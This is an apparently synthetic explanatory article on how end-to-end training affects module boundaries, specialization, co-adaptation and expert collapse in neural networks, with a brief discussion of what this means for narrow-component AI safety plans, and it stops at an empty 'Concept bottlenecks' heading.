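# Module boundaries and specialization when neural networks are trained end to end

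## What joint training does to a system made of parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers often build a network out of modules, which are parts with their own weights and a defined input and output, and they usually intend each module to do a particular job. In a robot, one module might turn a camera image into a list of objects, and the next might choose a movement from that list. A boundary is whatever keeps two modules apart. At minimum, the modules have separate weights. A boundary can also include a restricted interface, where one module passes only something like a short list of labels to the next, or a block that stops the training signal from crossing between them.

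Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction. In a chain of modules, only the last module's output feeds directly into the loss, so the earlier modules get their gradients through backpropagation. LeCun's lecture notes, *Machine Learning and Pattern Recognition*, derive the method one module at a time. Given how much the loss changes with a module's output, the chain rule of calculus gives how much it changes with that module's weights and with its input. That input is the previous module's output, so the same calculation can be repeated backward through the chain until every weight has a gradient.

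End-to-end training, or joint training, adjusts all the modules together using the gradient of one final loss. Designers don't have to invent a separate objective for each module, and every training step aims at the result they want. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) acknowledges these advantages but points out that the training procedure ignores how the designer divided the problem among the modules, so nothing ensures that a module learns its intended role, or only that role.

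The same applies to the mixture-of-experts layers inside many large language models. Each layer contains parallel modules called experts, and a learned function called the router chooses only a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). The final loss trains the router and experts together.

### Why the final loss leaves the parts undetermined

Take two modules in a row, f and then g, so that the output for an input x is g(f(x)). Let h be any invertible function, meaning one that a second function h⁻¹ exactly undoes. Now replace f by h∘f (do f, then h) and replace g by g∘h⁻¹ (do h⁻¹, then g). The output becomes

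g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x)),

which is what it was before. This holds for every x, so the loss is the same on every example, and more data of the same kind cannot favour the original pair over the altered one. The final loss constrains only the composition.

For example, if a thermometer and the heating controller that uses its readings both switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the house stays just as warm. But if somebody then replaces the thermometer with one that reports in Celsius, as the manual specifies, the controller will treat the readings as Fahrenheit and overheat the house.

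How much of this freedom a network has depends on its architecture, because the network must be able to compute both altered modules. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects the known cases. Where one matrix multiplication follows another with nothing in between, h can be any invertible matrix. A layer of ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero) permits rescaling each unit by a positive factor and reordering the units. A layer of tanh units (which squash their input along an S-shaped curve) permits reordering the units and flipping their signs, and mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, tanh networks have no other exact freedom. A boundary where one module ends in a matrix multiplication and the next begins with one therefore leaves about as much freedom as an engineer could allow. *Parameter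 Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) stresses that each of these equivalent settings has its own hidden activations, and at a module boundary those activations are what one module passes to the next.

All of this shows only that the modules can drift without increasing the final loss. The smallest possible example shows that training can also make them drift.

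### Two multipliers

Module A multiplies its input by a, and module B multiplies A's output by b. The system should multiply by 6, and the designer intends a = 2 and b = 3. Suppose A is already correct, but B is untrained, at b = 1. For an input of 1, the loss is ½(ab − 6)².

The gradient for a is (ab − 6)b and the gradient for b is (ab − 6)a. At the start ab = 2, so the error is −4, the gradients are −4 and −8, and both weights go up. A had nothing wrong with it, but its gradient contains the error that B caused, and training has no term that identifies which part caused it.

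Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, work out where such a pair ends up under gradient flow, the idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Throughout training, a times its rate of change equals b times its rate of change, so a² − b² stays at its starting value, which here is 4 − 1 = 3. Training stops when ab = 6, and the only positive numbers that meet both conditions are roughly a = 2.77 and b = 2.16. The output is then exactly right, although both modules are wrong. In the notation above, h is multiplication by about 1.39, which A has picked up and B cancels.

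Real training takes finite steps, but Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) show in *Transformative or Conservative?* that, under suitable assumptions, it still approximately conserves such quantities, with an error that shrinks as the square of the step size. They also analyze a simplified version of Adam, a widely used optimizer, that moves every weight by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. For two single numbers, it conserves |a| − |b| instead. In the example that difference is 1, so training ends at a = 3 and b = 2, and the modules have swapped roles.

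| Training | a | b | Output | A beside a correct B (b = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended values | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Joint, gradient flow | 2.77 | 2.16 | 6 | 8.3 |
| Joint, simplified Adam | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| A frozen | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The last column shows what would happen if an engineer replaced B with a part built to specification. This problem is usually called co-adaptation. The modules have adjusted to each other's peculiarities, so each works only with its partner.

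How far A drifts from its job depends on the starting values and scale of the weights, which no designer chose with drift in mind. If B starts near 0 instead of 1, A ends at about 2.89. If A's job is to multiply by 20 and the target is 60, training with the same untrained B moves A only to about 20.2, because the larger of two very unequal weights receives the smaller gradient. Nam and colleagues describe the same effect in whole layers, where the heavier layer stays nearly fixed.

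The simple remedy is to freeze A, so that only B's gradient is used and b climbs to 3. A stop-gradient, an operation that passes values forward unchanged but sends no gradient back, is more flexible. Placed on A's output, it lets B train on what A produces while A can still learn from a loss of its own. However, the final loss can then no longer correct A. If A had been stuck at 2.5, B would have settled at 2.4 to compensate, and A would have stayed wrong. Another remedy keeps the gradient and adds a second loss on A's output, such as ½(a − 2)². Only a = 2 and b = 3 bring both losses to zero. But choosing this second loss requires knowing that the right value of a is 2, and in a large network the right value is often unknown.

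Joint training can also make learning harder. Glasmachers stacked small modules, each meant to take one of ten symbols and reproduce it through a narrow middle layer. One module learned this easily. Each module added to the stack multiplied the training time by roughly ten, and with five modules, eight of ten runs had not finished after a billion gradient computations. Modules did learn when their neighbours were already trained and frozen. He concedes that his test systems are contrived, and people have since trained far deeper networks end to end without trouble, so the breakdown seems a weaker argument than his observation about roles. His stack illustrates that observation, because the error would still be zero if the first module scrambled the ten symbols and the last unscrambled them.

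### What can survive

"Did the modules survive joint training?" is several questions, and they can have different answers.

The modules still have separate weights, which is the easiest property to check. This is true almost by construction, since a and b are still two numbers in two places. But *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) starts from the observation that separation in the architecture does not ensure that modules acquire meaningful roles.

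A module is specialized if it contributes much more to one kind of input or task than to others. The standard test is ablation, which means switching a part off to see what breaks. The result is more selective the more the part's supposed job suffers and the less other jobs do. Specialization can appear even where nobody drew a module boundary. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, then froze the weights and searched for the subset of weights that the first sum needed. Deleting that subset from a recurrent network cut accuracy on the first sum from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%.

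Specialization can also be present but hard to find. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks. They looked for a double dissociation between two tasks that share no computation, meaning that ablating one part should harm only the first task and ablating another part only the second. They scored the results with an index that weighs selective harm against collateral damage. In networks with tanh units, ablating groups of neurons scored 0.00, while ablating directions in the neurons' combined activity, after a suitable linear transformation, scored 0.47. Both functions were present but spread across the same neurons, so failing to find specialization at the level of neurons is weak evidence that a network has none.

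A module is separable if someone can remove it, replace it or use it alone with a predictable effect on the rest of the system. The drifted multipliers are not separable, as the output of 8.3 shows. The functions that Saha and colleagues found are partly separable, because an experimenter can switch one off but cannot extract it as a set of neurons and run it elsewhere.

A part can also be judged by whether it does the job a person named for it. After joint training, A multiplied by 2.77, although it was labeled as multiplying by 2. The addition networks are a subtler case. An engineer would probably have wanted one adder, used twice, but Csordás and colleagues found two with few weights in common, even though the operation was identical. Those networks were specialized, but they divided the work differently than the engineer would have.

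A fifth property is whether a narrow component stays narrow after joint training. A narrow component is a module or model that has one limited set of capabilities and lacks others. The other four properties don't determine whether it stays narrow. A translation module could keep its own weights, translate as labelled, and swap out cleanly, but still have learned to write malware during joint training.

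Plans to build AI from narrow components depend most on knowing what each part cannot do, because their safety rests on no single part being able to do too much. Someone has to inspect each part, establish what it does and does not do, and rely on that finding once the parts are connected. If the builders then train the whole assembly on one final loss, perhaps because performance improves, the finding only describes the modules as they were before that training. Joint training changes every module in whatever way lowers the final loss, which can include taking on part of another module's job. Testing the assembly's output will not reveal the change, since the output of the two multipliers was correct. A builder who wants to rely on the inspection has to freeze the parts, block the gradients between them, or inspect them again after training.

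### A harder case: two modules and two digits

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a network of two recurrent modules with 25 neurons each. Each module receives an image of a different handwritten digit, and the network must return one of the two digits. Which one it must return depends on whether the digits are both odd or both even. The obvious division of labour is for each module to identify its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. They controlled how many connections ran between the modules and trained the network on the overall task alone.

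Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify each digit from one module's activity. They ablated a module and recorded how much worse a classifier reading from both modules became. They also checked how far a module's activity stayed the same when only the other module's digit changed. On all three measures, specialization was weak even with only about a tenth of the possible connections between modules in place, which the standard measure counts as strongly modular. It rose sharply only when almost no connections were left. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, reported that two of the three measures did not begin to rise until fewer than 1% of the connections remained, which is still up to 100 connections in each direction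 for a task that needs one bit.

After joint training, the modules still had separate weights and separate inputs, and the network performed well above chance. But the modules mostly did not specialize. They were not separable either, since removing one did not neatly remove the ability to identify one digit and leave the other intact. The job named for each module, "identify your own digit and pass on one bit", is a poor description of what either one did.

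The fifth property also failed, and this is the result that should worry a designer of narrow components. A module that never received the second image still carried enough information for a probe to identify the digit in that image. This shows only that the information is present, and the module may not use it. But the probe is itself a small trained layer, and anyone could attach another layer to use the information.

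Cutting the connections further does bring specialization back, but test accuracy falls as they go.

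## Small networks where the correct division of labour is known

Béna and Goodman could tell that their modules had divided the work badly because they had designed the task and knew what a good division would look like. Other researchers have also built tasks from known pieces, trained networks with enough modules to cover them, and checked which module does what. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) compared a loss that makes the modules, called experts, cooperate with one that makes them compete, and showed that the outcome can depend on how the loss treats the modules' outputs.

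### Cooperating and competing experts

Their system has several expert networks and a gating network, or gate, which does the job of a router. For a given input, expert i produces an output oᵢ and the gate gives it a share pᵢ. The shares add up to 1, and the correct output is d. Some earlier systems blended the outputs in proportion to the shares and penalized the squared error of the blend:

E = ||d − Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ||²

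Changing oᵢ by a small amount changes the blend by pᵢ times that amount, so the gradient for expert i is

∂E/∂oᵢ = −2pᵢ(d − Σⱼ pⱼoⱼ).

The bracket contains the error of the whole blend, which is the same for every expert, rather than the expert's own error, d − oᵢ. Jacobs and colleagues call this a strong coupling. When one expert changes, the gradients of all the others change too, and many experts end up contributing to every case.

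Their competitive loss treats the shares as probabilities of picking a single expert:

E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½||d − oᵢ||²)

The exponential is close to 1 for an expert near the target and close to 0 for one far away, so the loss is low if the gate gives a large share to an accurate expert. To get the gradient, call the sum S. The derivative of −log S is −1/S times the derivative of S. Only one term of S contains oᵢ, and its derivative is the term itself multiplied by (d − oᵢ). Therefore

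∂E/∂oᵢ = −hᵢ(d − oᵢ), where hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½||d − oᵢ||²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½||d − oⱼ||²).

Each expert now moves toward the target in proportion to its own error. The other experts affect only hᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast expert i moves.

Suppose two experts output 0 and 4, the gate gives each a share of ½, and the target is 1. The blend is 2, which is 1 too high. Under the blend loss both experts have a gradient of +1, so gradient descent lowers both outputs. This moves the expert at 4 towards the target, but it moves the expert at 0, which was more accurate, away from it. If the gate stays fixed, training ends with outputs of −1 and 3, which average to the target even though both are wrong, much like the two multipliers. Letting the gate learn doesn't solve this, because shares of ¾ and ¼ would also bring the blend to 1 without correcting either expert.

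Under the competitive loss, h is about 0.98 for the expert at 0 and 0.02 for the expert at 4. The gradients are −0.98 and +0.05, so the nearer expert moves up toward the target while the other hardly moves and keeps most of what it has learned for other inputs. The gate also shifts toward the nearer expert, because the gradient for the gate's raw score for expert i (the number it converts into a share) is pᵢ − hᵢ.

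Jacobs and colleagues also considered averaging the experts' separate squared errors. In the example, that gives gradients of −1 and +3. Both experts move the right way, but the worse one moves three times as fast, so this loss is poor at getting them to specialize early in training. Jacobs and colleagues report that it works, but less well than the logarithmic one.

"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested the competitive loss on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with each sound described by two resonance frequencies. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and each expert could separate sounds only with a straight line. At first all the experts moved toward the same compromise line. Once some began to receive more error from one pair than the other, the experts took on different pairs. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size and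 were equally accurate. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended with practically no share of the output. This did no harm here, because two or three lines were enough for the task.

But a task can have more than one sensible division. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) applied the competitive loss to ten vowels. When the gate received only the resonance frequencies, the experts tended to divide the vowels by tongue position. One expert always handled the four front vowels, while several shared the back vowels in ways that varied between runs. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, the experts divided the speakers, roughly into men, women and children. In one typical run, a single expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children, though no expert handled more than 43% of the women.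 The experts received only the resonance frequencies in both cases, so the gate's input had a large effect on what each expert learned.

### One module for each rule

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, removed this ambiguity by generating data from explicit rules. In their simplest task, each example consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label naming one of R rules. For rule r the correct answer is

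y = αᵣx₁ + βᵣx₂,

where each rule has its own fixed α and β. They built similar tasks for recurrent networks and for attention, the operation that transformers use to look up information elsewhere in a sequence. All rules were equally common, and every modular network had exactly as many modules as there were rules, so the ideal division was one rule per module.

They compared four types of model, each with roughly the same number of weights. In the three modular types, the system multiplies each module's output by that module's share and adds the results.

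| Model | How the modules get their shares |
| --- | --- |
| Monolithic | No modules: one network receives the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular | Each module computes its own share from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A learned function computes the shares from the rule label alone |
| GT-Modular | The experimenters give the rule's own module a share of 1 and the others 0 |

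"GT" stands for ground truth. With enough capacity, each model in the table can compute anything the model below it can. For example, Modular-op becomes GT-Modular if its learned function copies the rule label. So when a Modular network ends up with a poor division, training has failed to find a solution that the architecture could represent.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models. They varied the number of rules from 2 to 32, used five model sizes, and had the models output either a number or a yes-or-no classification. For each combination, they drew five random sets of rules and trained from five random starting points.

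To measure the division of labour, they recorded an activation matrix A, in which Aᵣₘ is the average share of module m on examples of rule r. Here is a simple case with four rules:

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average use p(m) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

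Module 3 never does anything, and module 4 handles two rules. This is collapse: some modules go unused while others take over several jobs. One of their collapse metrics looks at the least-used module:

C = 1 − R · minₘ p(m)

One collapse metric is 0 if all modules get equal use and 1 if any module gets none, so here it is 1. A second collapse metric accounts for the under-use of all the modules.

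The alignment metric asks how far A is from a perfect division:

s = min over P of d(A, P)

P ranges over the permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in every row and column and so assign each rule its own module. The distance d is the sum of the absolute differences between entries, divided by the most that two such matrices could differ, which is 8 here. In the table, the nearest perfect division assigns rule 4 to module 3. Two entries then differ by 1, so the distance is 2/8 = 0.25.

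If every module had a share of 0.25 on every rule, the collapse metric would be 0 but the alignment score would be 0.75. Equal use of the modules is therefore not evidence that they specialize. Two other metrics agreed with alignment in the experiments. One is based on how much information a module's activity gives about the rule, and the other on whether module use follows changes in how common the rules are.

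GT-Modular performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. With few rules, a monolithic network often did as well or better. The networks that learned how to divide the work among their modules specialized more than they would have with a random division, but they fell well short of one rule per module, and some of their modules were underused. Both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. Modular networks still generally outperformed monolithic ones, but often only slightly.

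In Modular-op, the gate received only the rule label, so the two random numbers could not affect its routing. Modular-op still specialized only slightly better than Modular, so having the right information was not enough for training to find the right division of labour.

Part of the reason may be that Mittal and colleagues computed the loss from a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, which couples the modules in the way Jacobs and colleagues had criticized three decades earlier. GT-Modular avoids this coupling because only one module has a nonzero weight. The experiments did not include gates that pick a single module, and the team did not tune the training settings for each model. The experiments also used simple linear rules and unlimited fresh data. The size of the gap could easily change under other conditions, but better settings are unlikely to remove it entirely at 32 rules.

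### How modules fall out of use

Collapse reinforces itself. The gradient of the blend loss contains the factor pᵢ, so a module with a share of 0.9 gets nine times the gradient of a module with a share of 0.1. It improves faster and becomes the better choice, so the gate raises its share again. If the gate picks only one module, the others get no gradient from the task loss on that example.

Rossigneux and Haroun point out a related problem in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. A module that learns something broadly useful early on is at first the best choice for many different inputs. Sending them all to that module lowers the loss immediately, but the other modules then don't get the examples they need to improve.

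The usual way to prevent uneven use of modules is to add a penalty for it, such as the load-balancing loss in language models. In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) do without this penalty. They record which module handles each training example and start with random assignments, so every module begins with a mixed sample of the data. Training then alternates between reassigning examples and improving the modules.

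To reassign an example, the algorithm draws a few candidate modules from the gate's current probabilities. It compares them with the module already assigned and keeps the one with the highest value of

p(correct answer | input, module) × p(module | input).

It then holds the assignments fixed and takes many gradient steps, training the modules on their assigned examples and the gate to predict the assignments. This is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for data with a hidden category. Kirsch and colleagues stress that preventing collapse requires enough gradient steps between reassignments. Presumably a module needs time to learn from its examples before it can be compared fairly with the others.

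In these experiments, collapsed networks also fit the data worse than networks that had not collapsed. Collapse was a worse solution that training got stuck in, rather than an efficient one that designers dislike because they want tidy modules.

Their toy problem had two clusters of inputs. The correct output was a rotated copy of the input for one cluster and a rescaled copy for the other. With two modules, the loss fell to zero. Each module learned one transformation, and the gate learned to pick the right module every time. End-to-end learning can evidently find the correct division in at least some cases, although two rules was also the easiest setting that Mittal and colleagues tried.

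The results on real data were more mixed. On a small collection of English text, a network that chose one of 15 modules for each word reached a perplexity of 229.7, compared with 247.4 for a network with one fixed module. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better. Some modules specialized in recognizable contexts, such as numerals and the beginnings of sentences. But a network that chose three of 15 modules scored 246.5, worse than the 241.3 of a network with three fixed modules. On images, the modules raised accuracy on the training data but not on new data, because the gate had overfitted to particular features.

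### Two copies of the same skill

Csordás and colleagues distinguish specialization from reuse, which means applying the same weights whenever the network needs the same operation. Their networks learned two separate adders where one would have been enough.

Their method freezes the network's weights and assigns each one a probability of being kept. They train these probabilities on one operation while penalizing the number of weights kept, until roughly the weights that the operation needs remain. They applied this to networks that either added or multiplied two numbers, depending on an instruction, using the same input and output units for both. The weights kept for the two operations overlapped in the input and output layers but much less in the layers between, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

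When only the addition weights were kept, a feedforward network tended to add even when instructed to multiply. A recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

Csordás and colleagues compared these networks with the double adders and concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Addition and multiplication with common inputs and outputs shared more weights than two identical additions with separate ones. They propose that this is because reusing an adder requires bringing the numbers to it and taking the answer away without altering either. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, and learning weights that only move it seems to be hard.

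Networks also tended not to reuse weights across a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. In principle, a new first layer could unscramble the pixels and the later layers could stay the same. The networks mostly learned new weights in the later layers anyway, and shared old ones only when they ran out of free capacity.

This is a problem for attempts to remove a capability by finding the module responsible for it. In a test on the first pair of numbers, deleting one adder would have appeared to remove addition completely, although the network could still add.

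Networks can also divide skills more finely than the concepts people use to describe them. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate all kinds of commands, such as "jump twice", into sequences of moves. They then searched for the weights needed for a training set in which "jump" appeared only by itself, although other actions appeared in combinations. These weights were not enough to translate combinations containing "jump", and almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump move were missing. The networks had evidently learned separate weights for particular combinations instead of the one general rule for "twice" that an engineer would have expected.

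### Training one module at a time

Glasmachers, whose stacked modules became very slow to train together, also built a small planning task in which joint training often failed outright. A simulated robot has to choose five moves in advance to reach a goal on a grid. One module, the world model, predicts where a move will take the robot and what reward it will receive. Another module selects the moves. The task has only 1,024 possible sequences of moves, and 25 of them reach the goal.

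When the modules learned at the same time, 47 of 100 runs succeeded. In the other 53, the robot settled into turning on the spot, which avoids penalties. Each module learned without trouble on its own, the world model from random moves and the move selector from an accurate world model. Glasmachers therefore suggests training the world model first, though he concedes that random moves would explore a larger world inefficiently.

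He presents this as a failure of end-to-end learning, but the mechanism differs from the one in the two multipliers. As he describes the procedure, the gradient from planning changes only the move selector, and the world model learns from the outcomes it observes. But the move selector determines which outcomes the world model observes. If the move selector stops selecting forward moves, the world model never learns what lies ahead, and the plans stay bad. A stop-gradient between the modules would not help, because the move selector harms the world model through its training data.

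He also placed up to four of his symbol-copying modules on top of a digit classifier that was about 99.3% accurate by itself. With two added modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognize all ten digits, and with four, no run did. Training with four added modules still failed when the classifier started with well-trained filters (the weights that detect visual patterns), but it did not destroy the filters. This is probably because so little useful gradient got through the untrained modules.

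### When separate structure gives separate function

Béna and Goodman cut the connections between their two digit-reading modules and also varied the data, the module size, and how information entered and left the network, to find out when the modules would specialize.

Specialization requires separable inputs. It fell when the two digits matched more often than chance, because knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other. Giving one module letters instead of digits increased it. Having few neurons also increased specialization, as having few connections had.

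Whether the number of connections or the size of the modules matters more for specialization depends on the modules' inputs. If each module receives only its own digit, information about the other digit can reach it only through the connections, so the number of connections matters most. If both modules receive both digits, specialization is weaker and module size matters more. The modules then specialize when a single module is too small to identify both digits.

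Specialization also depended on how the modules' outputs were combined. It increased when a layer of only five neurons sat between the modules and the final output, and decreased when each module had its own output and the stronger one decided the answer. This second result seems to conflict with Jacobs and colleagues, who used competition to produce specialists, but the difference in tasks is a likely reason. In the vowel experiment, one expert can handle a whole example, so experts can divide up the examples. In the digit task, every example involves both digits, so a module has to learn something about each to produce the winning output.

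Competition does seem to work when a system can divide its inputs into groups. Rossigneux and Haroun (August 2026) divided a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into four modules. For each image, only the most active module stays on. One added loss term favours a clear winner for each image, and another favours equal use of the modules across many images. Neither term uses the image labels.

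Accuracy on a set of 100 image classes was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between an image's class and the chosen module, a measure of how much knowing one tells you about the other, rose from 0.04 to 0.65, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules. A third network, trained with a penalty that encouraged its weights to cluster within modules, reached only 0.05, so clustering the weights had almost no effect on mutual information by itself.

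Rossigneux and Haroun also trained the network with all four modules on and the added loss terms still in place. Which module was strongest for an image still came to depend on the image's class, but the modules did not work reliably when run one at a time because they had co-adapted. Modules that must work alone apparently also need to train alone, at least on the examples they are supposed to handle.

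The ablation results are less impressive than the mutual information. When the researchers switched off a module in one layer, the classes that normally used it lost 22.4 percentage points of accuracy and the other classes lost 11.4, a gap of 11.0 points. But the gap was 10.6 points in an ordinary network divided into the same number of modules. Mutual information in that layer rose about eighteenfold, while the ablation gap barely changed. The evidence was stronger in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network.

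Even the classes that lost their usual module kept well over half of their accuracy on average, so the other modules could evidently perform much of its function. This may be desirable in an image classifier, but not if the module is meant to confine an ability.

The experiments used small image models with one to three divided layers, and the method has not yet been tested on larger models or language. The term for equal use also relies on the jobs being about equally common, which seems unlikely for most collections of real skills.

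### How far toy results carry

Small experiments are useful for refuting general claims. The rule experiments are a counterexample to the claim that if a network has enough modules, each will naturally end up with a job, even if larger networks behave well. The two-module problem that Kirsch and colleagues solved refutes the claim that end-to-end learning can never find the correct division.

Failure rates generalize much less well. The 53 failed planning runs reflect one grid, one set of rewards and one training procedure. Even the trends are hard to extrapolate to a large language model, which differs from these networks in several ways at once. It has far more skills to divide among its modules, and having more to divide worsened the results in Mittal and colleagues' experiments. It may also have spare capacity, which discouraged specialization in the digit networks. But its inputs are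 much more varied than pairs of digits, and more varied inputs encouraged specialization. The small experiments don't show which of these effects would dominate.

The correct division of labour is also unknown for a language model. The alignment metric requires a list of rules, and nobody has such a list for written language. A researcher has to propose categories, such as topics or parts of speech, and test whether the experts follow them. If they don't, they may still have divided the work in a way the researcher didn't think of. For example, someone who looked only for vowel specialists in the network that divided its speakers into men, women and children would have missed that division.

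## Modules with named jobs: question-answering networks and concept bottlenecks

Researchers can work with real photographs and text and still know the intended division of labour if they decide in advance what each part is for. A neural module network does this by giving each module a named job, such as finding objects. A concept bottleneck model does it by naming every number that passes from its first module to its second. In both designs, people can check the names against what the parts actually do.

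### A question as a program

Early neural module networks, as Berlot-Attwell (2021) describes in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, answered questions about simple pictures, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" A component called the parser first turns the question into a program. With the module names that later versions use, the program is roughly

exists(and(find[red], relocate[above](find[circle])))

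The network runs the program from the inside out. The "find" module marks the circles in the picture, and "relocate" moves those marks to the area above. A second call to "find" marks the red shapes. The "and" module keeps the places with both kinds of mark, and "exists" returns yes if any are left. A different question produces a different arrangement of the same modules. The program also serves as an explanation of the answer.

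The explanation is correct only if each module does the job it is named for, and training on the final answer alone doesn't ensure that. To count black dogs, for example, a network runs count(filter[black](find[dogs])). The find module should mark every dog, and filter should keep the black ones. But if find marks only the black dogs and filter passes on whatever it receives, the count is the same.

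The find module could do this even though the program gives it only the word "dogs", because modern language encoders compute each word's representation from the whole sentence. The representation of "dogs" can therefore also contain information about "black".

### Checking the modules' work

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured module-wise faithfulness, their term for how often modules perform the operations they are named for. They used correct programs so that the parser's mistakes would not affect the modules' scores.

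In their image task, the network must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each photograph, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging in its output. For 536 examples, people drew the boxes that each module should have selected. A selected box (probability above 0.5) is correct if its overlap with a drawn box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the fraction of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of drawn boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The best possible average F1 was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

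The text task asks questions about a paragraph, and the modules spread a total probability of 1 over its words. People marked the phrases that each module should have selected for 215 questions. The score is

I = −Σᵢ log(probability on phrase i),

so lower is better. If there are two correct phrases, a module that puts half of its probability on each scores 1.39 (using natural logarithms), and one that puts 1% on each scores 9.2. With two phrases, 1.39 is the best possible score, so the numbers are only useful for comparing networks on the same questions.

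Here are the results for images:

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network, no modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with a small overlap-aware counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained find and filter | 69.6% | 0.36 |
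| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network with the flexible counter was almost as accurate as the ordinary one, but its modules mostly didn't do their jobs. This counter receives the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities, so it can do the finding and filtering itself. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counter still returned the correct answer, three.

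### What design and supervision changed

The second counter has no weights and adds up the probabilities. The count can be right only if the earlier modules produce suitable probabilities, so the gradient pushes them toward their jobs. But this counter counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts twenty boxes at 5% each as one object. The third counter has fewer than 300 weights and learns to discount overlapping and doubtful boxes. It has no access to the image either.

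Subramanian and colleagues isolated the word that a module needed by blanking out the rest of the sentence before encoding. Without this change, a module that should have found llamas selected none, presumably because it was selecting only llamas that were eating, and the photograph had none. They pretrained the find and filter modules on a different set of images, with labels for the correct boxes.

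Together, the changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47, still only about half of the possible 0.89, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The find module rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while relocate fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Relocate often has to pick out small things, such as tongues, that are hard to put a bounding box around. If the average counts every use of a module separately, overall faithfulness rises less, from 0.39 to 0.55.

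On text, supervising intermediate outputs improved faithfulness without lowering the answer score. A network trained on answers and 4,000 example programs scored 11.2 for faithfulness, where lower is better, and 65.3 out of 100 for its answers. Subramanian and colleagues then added a loss on the outputs of the modules that pick out numbers and dates, using labels from simple heuristics. Faithfulness improved to 6.5 and the answer score rose slightly, to 65.7. The ordinary find module, which had no labels of its own, also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, so joint training can evidently pass corrections as well as errors between modules.

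The choice of modules also affected faithfulness, where lower scores are better. One version of the text network had a module that could answer directly from the paragraph and skip the program. Removing it improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Having too few modules can also reduce faithfulness. If no module sorts numbers, the find module has to return only the longest touchdown instead of all of them. Without the sorting and comparison modules, faithfulness was 8.4, which Subramanian and colleagues describe as a deterioration, apparently from 6.5.

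On images, faithful modules did not cope better with new arrangements, and the least faithful network tended to do best. On text, Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions about maximums and tested them on questions about minimums. Supervising the modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. Faithfulness can help a lot, but this evidence doesn't support a general rule.

Berlot-Attwell describes related work from the same period, including an earlier type of module network that failed on new arrangements even when it received the correct programs. A version that passed much smaller outputs between modules succeeded on nearly all of them, although it also differed in other ways. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner gives most operations a fixed implementation. Training can't change what these operations do, but people have to write any new operation by hand.

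### Concept bottlenecks

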